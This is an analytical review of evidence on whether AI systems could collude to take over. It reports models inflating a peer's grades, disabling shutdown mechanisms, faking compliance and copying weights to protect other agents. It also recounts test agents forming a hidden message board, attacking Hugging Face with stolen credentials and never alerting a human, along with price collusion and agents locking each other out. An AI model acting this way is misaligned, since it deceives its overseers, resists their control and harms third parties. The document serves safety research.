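Communication is the clearest advantage of AI partners. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects AI systems to exchange parts of their internal representations directly. A system could send something like a function for recognising a messy concept, rather than a single word for it. AI systems could also bargain faster. The blogger sometimes gives up on using a copyrighted picture because getting permission takes too long, whereas two AI systems might agree on a price within seconds.

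Models from different companies represent ideas differently, so unlike copies of one model, they would need a shared format before they could communicate in this way. Speed matters less when a system is deciding months ahead whether to join a plot, because it can wait a week for people to answer. Once the plot is under way, it needs partners that respond immediately.

Similar training could give models from different companies similar goals or habits of thought. But models learn mostly from human writing, and developers then train them to help their users. Similar systems may also compete with each other if their goals require the same computers.

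It is less clear whether AI systems can predict each other better than they can predict people. Evolution has strongly selected humans for the ability to model one another, and the blogger Bayesian Investor expects developers to put less emphasis on this skill in AI. He or she therefore thinks that AI systems at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate as closely as some theorists fear. Such systems would also have better evidence about people than about each other, because the written record includes many promises that people kept or broke but nothing about how AI systems treat their partners after a takeover. Copies of one model can predict each other more easily, as long as their instructions are similar.

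People can rely on courts and governments to enforce promises, but AI systems could not unless people changed the law. AI systems might find other ways to enforce promises. Bayesian Investor mentions that the Amish can negotiate lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. The promise is credible because an Amish community reliably expels any member who starts a lawsuit. A coalition of AI systems could likewise threaten to expel any member that broke a promise, which would work as long as the members expected to need each other later.

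People could also build a better track record by publicly keeping their promises to AI systems, but they have made few so far.

People want to stay in charge, so an AI system that sides with them has to accept some human control. Another AI system may not demand this, but it may compete for the same resources, unless the two are copies that share a goal.

An AI system could also cooperate well with individual people while colluding with other AI systems against people in general. Bayesian Investor compares this to cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate with each other to have cats spayed, through social pressure and arrangements among vets, and cats cannot take part in those discussions.

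### An argument over *AI 2027*

Several of these points came up in a debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese AI systems secretly make a deal. In a 2025 response, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument but doubted its ending, because he thought people could use AI to defend themselves against engineered viruses, hacking and manipulation. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, answered him point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and others joined in.

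Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that AI systems would be building those defences. If the best systems were all in one coalition, they could fail to build a crucial defence or build a poor version of it. He added that having hundreds of leading companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. A commenter, GideonF, was less sure, because one of three such systems might get a better deal by helping humanity defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80% of all future resources than by splitting everything three ways. If both plans were equally likely to succeed, the system should prefer the human offer even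 if it trusted people only half as much as the other systems.

Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither enforce it nor check that it was genuine, and that the system would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis expected the system to tamper with any tool it gave people to verify its good faith. Even if it gave them a mathematical proof, it might use the proof to exploit a bug in the software that checked it.

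In another part of the discussion, Tom Davidson asked why AI systems would collude with each other and not with some human group. If just one misaligned faction sided with people, it could report all the others, and people can make offers openly. Finnveden supported offering deals but gave three reasons why they might not prevent a takeover by systems far smarter than people:

- The AI systems would probably find some way to communicate with each other.
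- People were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources.
- Beyond some level of ability, people probably couldn't judge which AI systems were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave people in control.

Davidson answered each of these. He saw no reason why AI systems would communicate better with each other than with people. He thought people had the advantage in credibility because they could use legal institutions that they were committed to upholding. A system planning to break the law and lie its way to power would give its partners reason to doubt its promises. He compared this to revolutions, after which the victors often turn on one another because they have undermined the rule of law. He also thought people judging accusations might have evidence they could easily understand, such as a record of a system trying to copy itself out of its developer's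 control.

Finnveden replied that it didn't matter much who could make the better offer if people never made one. He put the chance that people would credibly offer AI systems large shares of the future below 50%, even supposing that doing so could prevent a takeover. He also expected AI systems to try to ensure that each of them still had bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. He said that a coordinated takeover would seem meaningfully less likely to him if someone could show that this was very difficult.

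Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while people might not. But he noted that only a few people would need to agree to pay, and that a system that gained little from resources beyond a certain point would not need a large share. Finnveden agreed about such systems and suggested that a large Bitcoin wallet might satisfy them. He thought people would need a government's help to make a deal with a system that wanted lasting leverage, because a few individuals could hardly grant legal rights that nobody would later reverse.

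Davidson is more convincing about promises, but Finnveden's point about leverage doesn't depend on them. That point applies only to some specialists, because one that would lose its leverage after a takeover might be better off relying on a human court.

The debate was about superintelligence, and several of the pessimists' points are weaker for specialised systems. A hacking specialist might be able to tamper with the software people used to check its good faith, but a specialist in persuasion or military planning probably couldn't. People could also ask one specialist to check another's claims, although this would help only if the checker was not part of the plot. Humans would still have to decide to make an offer, and specialisation does not make that more likely.

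### Do models prefer text written by AI?

The most widely discussed evidence that AI systems favour each other comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models prefer an item when a language model wrote its description. Each of the 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films in the study had a description written by people and others written by five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same five models then chose between the human version and a model's version, with each pair presented in both orders.

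In Żatuchin's (2026) reanalysis of the data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. For scientific abstracts, the difference between models and people may partly reflect better writing by GPT-4. In the study's first version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), human judges also chose GPT-4's abstracts over the originals 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore considered the evidence of bias inconclusive for abstracts but clear for products.

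The models were not told which texts were written by AI. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the preference might therefore not come from recognising an AI author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, noted that professionals typically write product descriptions and abstracts, so the human texts were not a weak comparison. That answers a concern about the quality of the human texts, but a model could still prefer a style regardless of who wrote the text.

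If models favoured their own kind, each might favour its own writing most. To test this, Żatuchin compared how often each model chose its own text with the rate expected from that text's popularity and the model's general preference for AI writing. Across all three sets of items, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, so any preference for a model's own writing must be small compared with the shared preference for AI text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, also showed no special preference for each other's text.

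Many of the choices also depended on the order of the options. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first description 92% of the time. In another, GPT-3.5 chose the second about nine times in ten. This bias can hide a preference. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model that automatically takes the first option in 80% of cases, and chooses the AI text in 90% of the rest, will appear to choose AI text only 58% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders prevents the bias from creating a false preference, but the bias can still mask a real one.

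Żatuchin found a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using two passages, one of which a model had written. The models favoured passages they had written by about 15 percentage points more than expected. But those passages also stated what the model already believed, so the model could have favoured them because it agreed with them, not because it recognised its own writing. Copies of one model share most of their beliefs, so they might find each other convincing for the same reason.

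These results show a preference for a style of writing. A human negotiator could benefit from it by having a language model draft the offer. Laurito and colleagues expect models to favour people who use AI help over people who don't, but a stylistic preference gives a model no reason to keep a secret for another AI system.

### Games with labelled partners

In other experiments, researchers do tell models who their partners are. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. They had 64 AI agents divide points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7, in the middle, was neutral, and lower-numbered columns favoured the agent's own group. In one version of the table, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column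 4 gave 15 to the agent's own group and 9 to the other.

The researchers varied how much the other recipient lost for each point the agent's own group gained. In one condition, both groups consisted of AI agents. In the second, they told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

| Loss to the other group per point gained | Average column, other group AI | Average column, other group human |
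|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 points | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the averages in both conditions were between 6.4 and 7.1. The agents therefore discriminated against other AI agents but treated humans about as fairly as members of their own group. A general loyalty to AI would produce the opposite result. Wang and colleagues think that models learn group bias from human writing, and that a separate norm about treating people well overrides it. They also found that the bias can return when agents doubt that the others are human.

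The instructions may explain some of the result. They described each agent as a student at the same school, so the agents may not have thought of their own group as AI systems. Telling a model that the other group is human may also prompt it to behave well. An AI system in a coalition to take power would have more at stake than points, and its own reasons to override a norm of good behaviour.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models cooperate differently when told they are playing against themselves. It paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each model had 10 points to contribute or keep, and got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing a model with its own name. They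 also told some models to prioritise the common good and others their own score.

When both players were told to prioritise the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if it was told its partner was also GPT-4o. When both were told to be selfish, it contributed 3.0 points more. The researchers then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models of their partner's identity in every round and no longer asked for their reasoning. The differences shrank to 0.5 and 0.1 points, in the same directions as before.

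In those games, the researchers lied about the partner's identity. In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to prioritise the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was told it was playing copies of itself, although the same instructions had slightly reduced its contributions in the earlier games.

Models clearly behave differently when told that a partner is like them, but whether they cooperate more or less depends on the instructions and the set-up. This looks more like an artefact of the prompt than a stable preference for copies. Long and Teplica never told a model that it was playing a person, so their experiments don't show whether models prefer AI partners to humans. They suggest doing this as a next step.

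Cooperation between AI systems and people also depends on how people treat AI partners. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with partners described as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The players' comments suggested that their behaviour depended on how they interpreted each partner and what they expected from it. An AI system considering a deal with people would need to know whether people would treat it as they treat each other.

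### Models that protect other models

The strongest apparent evidence of loyalty between AI systems comes from research on "peer-preservation", in which a model acts to stop people from shutting down another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a typical task, the model had to grade another AI agent's work, and a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In one case, the agent had managed a company's finances and made steady losses, so an honest grade was a C, the lowest available. In another task, the model had to move recent files off a server that was about to close and leave behind the older ones, which included the other agent's weights.

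All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, though no one had asked them to. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, pretended to comply when they thought people were watching, or copied its weights to another server. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the other agent from documents they read during the task.

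Lifeboat Foundation's *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a summary of the research, reports that Gemini 3 Flash tried to tamper with the shutdown mechanism to protect another agent 15% of the time if that agent had been uncooperative, and almost 100% of the time if it had been helpful. Models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another agent was present.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models might behave this way because they are copying human patterns of protecting others, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or feel "something resembling AI solidarity". Only the last motive would give AI partners an advantage over humans.

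A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, helps separate these explanations. It repeated some of the tests with the same history of working together, but replaced the other AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. Across the four models tested, there was no significant difference in how often they protected the human and the AI agent. A separate check confirmed that the models almost always described the employee as a person and the agent as an AI system.

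This counts against AI solidarity as the explanation, though it doesn't rule out a small difference. The comparison is also not perfectly even, because losing a job and being shut down are different harms. A model that thought shutdown was much worse might have protected the AI agent more often without favouring AI. The models also never had to choose between a person and an AI agent, as a potential member of a coalition would.

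The replication confirmed that models give more protection to agents with a better record of cooperation, but the rates were less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers reran that model with the same set-up, they also got different results, possibly because Google had changed it. More reasoning made Gemini more likely to protect the other agent, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally protected the other agent less than smaller ones did, so the behaviour doesn't simply increase with ability.

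At least some models protect other agents for reasons beyond confusion about the task. When Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, it almost always acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions, and gave a justification. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly, saying that shutting down the other agent would be unethical. Open refusal is much less useful to a conspiracy than secretly copying the other agent's weights.

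The experiments therefore show that models respond to past cooperation more than they favour other AIs. A person who has worked well with a model may get as much protection from it as an AI colleague would. This tendency could still help a coalition of AI systems form, because an agent that works mostly with other agents will build up a much longer history of cooperation with them than with people.

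## Cases in which groups of AI agents cooperated or fought

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, built up a history of cooperation in less than a week, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found one another, chose a joint project and made their own rules, whereas in most experiments on cooperation researchers choose the players and set the rules.

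The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

### How the group formed

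Each agent in the test had to break into a program through one particular weakness. In an estimated 30% to 40% of cases, that weakness doesn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed other agents working in parallel. On the evening of 8 July, one posted a request for help where the others could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

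Agents had the idea of a message board more than once. The founder of the main board didn't know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. OpenAI had erased an older board on 6 July when it replaced a server, but new agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. Erasing a group's messages may therefore stop its cooperation only briefly, because copies of the same model facing the same problem can have the same idea again.

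Being copies also helped the agents understand each other. They often immediately understood messages so terse that an outsider could hardly have followed them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that similar models working on similar tasks already shared the context. In earlier experiments, models often wrongly assumed that their partner knew things only they knew. That mistake does less harm when the partner is a copy working on nearly the same problem. Specialists with different training would not have this advantage.

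The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test, and at first only a minority looked for clues in data that Hugging Face held. On 11 July, one agent showed that it could read private data there, and the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Through a post on the board, all the agents learned that the plan could work and that the others knew this too. Conspirators normally can't make such an announcement without alerting people outside the plot, but no human was reading this board.

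### Assignments, rules and signatures

One agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others. It wrote in its reasoning, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents also passed parts of their work on to others, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random had received work that traced back to it.

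During the attack, other coordinators directed agents into specialised "lanes". Almost all the agents were copies of one model, so they specialised by role and pooled access, findings and time rather than different kinds of expertise. The coordinators' authority depended on the other agents' willingness to accept the work, and new agents often joined a lane with little deliberation.

The group may have depended heavily on its coordinators. Early on 12 July, a large number of runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators don't know. These included the runs of all eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The attack had slowed greatly by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Losing the coordinators was probably not the only cause of the slowdown, because the attack had also produced little that helped with the test.

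The agents developed rules for managing what they shared. HOLD was a request to wait, VETO blocked a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular file or job. In one team, only the owner was supposed to change a certain file. The file disappeared and the owner didn't reply. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

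A veto could prevent some misconduct. One agent asked the board for consent to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea.

At other times, coordination failed:

- An agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none replied.
- Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD.
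- A third wrongly predicted a wave of system restarts and persuaded others to rush their plans.

Agents could also post under any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered something unwanted. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and together sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures helped agents identify senders but, as the theory of enforcement would suggest, gave them no new reason to keep promises.

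### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task, and the others would learn from what happened. A lone agent couldn't have run them, because it would not have been there to see the result. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left. When one volunteer fell silent after an experiment, the others concluded within about ten minutes that its run had ended for good, and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

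Many volunteers thought they had already ruined their own chances of passing. One still had a very large budget, but others persuaded it to volunteer. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that believes this has almost nothing to lose, so even a slight wish to help the others is enough to make it volunteer.

Agents that still had something to lose were less willing to risk their own tasks on experiments that would inform the others. The first agent to propose one kind of experiment prepared its own version, then cancelled it minutes before finishing because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. Another promised to run an experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and apparently gave in after a third agent pressed it to keep its promise.

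Members of a takeover coalition would usually have much more to lose than a test result. But systems that expect their developers to retire or retrain them soon might be willing to join, since they too would have little to lose.

The agents also did surprisingly little free-riding. They could have pushed others to work on their tasks while contributing nothing themselves. A small fraction kept to their own tasks, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no attempts to exploit the rest. Agents mostly shared discoveries freely and rarely offered explicit trades, such as running a process for another agent in return for the same favour.

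This is very different from the public goods games in which o1 contributed almost nothing, and from the experiment in which copies of o3 withheld information from each other. Differences in training may explain some of it. The incentives also differed from those in the public goods games, because an agent gave up very little by posting a discovery and the agents weren't competing for a limited number of passes.

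### Why agents joined and why none told a human

The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not check the labels closely, so the figures are rough. These were the main ones:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
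| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had a self-interested reason to join, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Joining served both motives, because every agent could use information about the scorer without leaving less for the rest. Control over the world's resources is different, because the more one agent has, the less is left for the others. The agents at OpenAI never had to divide a prize, so they never faced the risk that their partners would betray them after winning.

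Two-thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. This is a small-scale example of agents seeking power, in the broad sense that Bales takes from Carlsmith, as a means to a modest end.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. These doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

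A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if the group were the proper authority.

None of the 1,200 agents alerted anyone, which weakens the argument that a large conspiracy is bound to leak. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or their decisions were not independent. Both are plausible for copies of one model that had no obvious way to report. A group of different models, each with a simple way to contact a person and a reward for doing so, might behave very differently.

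### Cotra's assessment and other readings

Cotra and her co-investigators concluded that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. They think agents joined the attack because they expected the group's research to be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. By 13 July, the group had not found the general method of cheating it was looking for. Much of its work also rested on a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score the test, which hundreds of agents working together for days did not correct.

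William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a more worrying interpretation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the foundation published on the same day as the investigators' report. He thinks the group made its members' behaviour worse, because agents treated their peers' actions as a justification. But he acknowledges that the group may have attracted agents that were prepared to misbehave anyway, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

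Anderson also expects such groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and so has more reason to recruit others. He calls the evidence from this incident mixed, since the group kept to the modest aim of doing well on a test. The main coordinator also seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack found nothing useful for that aim.

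Accounts differ somewhat on why the agents were so helpful. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes it taught agents to defer to one another by training them to work under an orchestrator. The investigators mention only that one researcher suggested training in collaboration as a possible explanation. They had no mandate to examine it.

Concern for other AI systems is another possibility. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models act as if other models' welfare matters. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for instances of their own model family than for other models. Claude was also more considerate when it had to sacrifice less to help, which resembles the pattern among the volunteers at OpenAI. But Cassel and colleagues consider it unclear whether such regard played any part in the Hugging Face attack, and their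 tests measure only behaviour that looks like concern.

If the agents cooperated mainly because they wanted the same information, specialised systems with different aims might not cooperate. A trained habit of accepting assignments could lead even systems with different aims to cooperate, but people might be able to exploit that habit by giving the agents orders themselves.

Several other facts limit what the incident reveals about takeover:

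- About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and almost all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.
- They had similar tasks and a common aim, and the investigators describe none that tried to gain power over people.
- OpenAI had switched off its filters on hacking for the test, which would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.
- The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

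GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. People investigating a real conspiracy between AI systems could face the same difficulty, because they might have no other way to read so much material quickly.

### A second message board

On 4 September 2026, researchers working with the Nightingale Collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers think these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

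These agents had to answer a series of timed questions by looking things up online. They were supposed to read the web but not write to it. Their first successful posts, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. In mid-June they began to message each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. Knowledge then spread quickly. When one agent described a way around a restriction, another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

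The agents' cooperation seems to have grown over about three weeks, from leaving notes to holding conversations. They may not have set out to form a group. Their motives are hard to judge because the researchers could see only their posts, not their reasoning.

The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after OpenAI-related internet addresses first visited the wiki. The researchers infer that OpenAI intervened. If so, people could still break up this group easily once they noticed it. Noticing may be harder, since *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had reached at least twelve more websites.

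The UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across separate test runs, using public code repositories. Anderson, who recounts the case, considers it less serious than OpenAI's. Emergence AI, an AI company that serves businesses, ran eight simulations of how frontier models handle cybersecurity threats, and found that agents colluded to bypass guardrails (Angelo, 2026, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*). Agents may behave differently in simulations than in real use, but OpenAI's agents had already colluded on the live internet.

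### Copies with incompatible tasks

Copies of one model can behave very differently when their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models, and each run lasted up to four hours.

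Anthropic calls the result a "turf war". All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as another agent's. Their shared training did not prevent this. Copies of one model cooperate reliably only if their instructions also give them compatible goals.

In some runs, one agent won by locking the others out, and in others, all but one gave up. Sometimes the agents worked out that they were in conflict because of their instructions rather than hostile intentions, and agreed on a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

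In some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before undoing the lockout and negotiating. Anthropic points out that models with greater ability to act can also use force more quickly. An agent that had seized something more valuable than a codebase might not give it back.

Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament that tested how well the program ran in each language, and let the winner take over the codebase. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others conceded.

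In this case, AI agents made an agreement that held without an outside enforcer. The losing agents put the agreement ahead of their users' instructions and gave up the goals those users had set. But they lost only a choice of programming language. A system that lost a contest for control of the world's resources would have far more reason to break the agreement.

In the turf wars, agents that reached a truce often cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. In the Hugging Face attack, where the agents shared a goal, the investigators found none that turned to a human. Conflicting goals do damage, but they can also give AI agents a reason to involve people.

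### Shared and conflicting goals compared

Sharing a goal helps agents most when they can divide the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 instances of an early Fable 5.2 together reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In another experiment in the paper, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and discuss their findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, or about 10 per million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while agents working separately found 21, or about 3 per million.

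However, the separate agents had been told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's discoveries were elsewhere. When Anthropic compared only discoveries in the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group's main advantage was that its members could choose where to look. They also built tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although they had started with identical instructions.

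Work in which each agent depends on the others is harder. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their members' changes into the shared code, and the older models did especially badly. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided clashes by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

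A coalition of specialists would also have to use facts that only one member knew. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of four agents to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to single members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The strongest models may therefore be starting to overcome the tendency to lose private knowledge in group discussions.

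Agents with different goals tend to do worse even when the differences are mild. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, had agents handle everyday tasks for users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the users did worse when each had their own agent than when one agent served them all. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clear priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget.

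Rivals can still collude if they have a common interest against someone else. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, AI agents cooperated at their customers' expense. Between three and eight agents sold goods, all with the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

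The pricing agents resemble a takeover coalition more than the Hugging Face group does, because each pursued its own profit and they cooperated only where their interests overlapped. Cooperation seems to depend less on whether agents have identical goals than on whether one agent's success prevents another's. Sellers can all gain from high prices at once, but agents trying to rewrite the same program in different languages cannot all succeed.

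Members of a takeover coalition would at first be in a position like the sellers', because they could gain jointly at people's expense. Once they had won, they could fight each other over the gains. Even copies of one model may not handle this change well. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.
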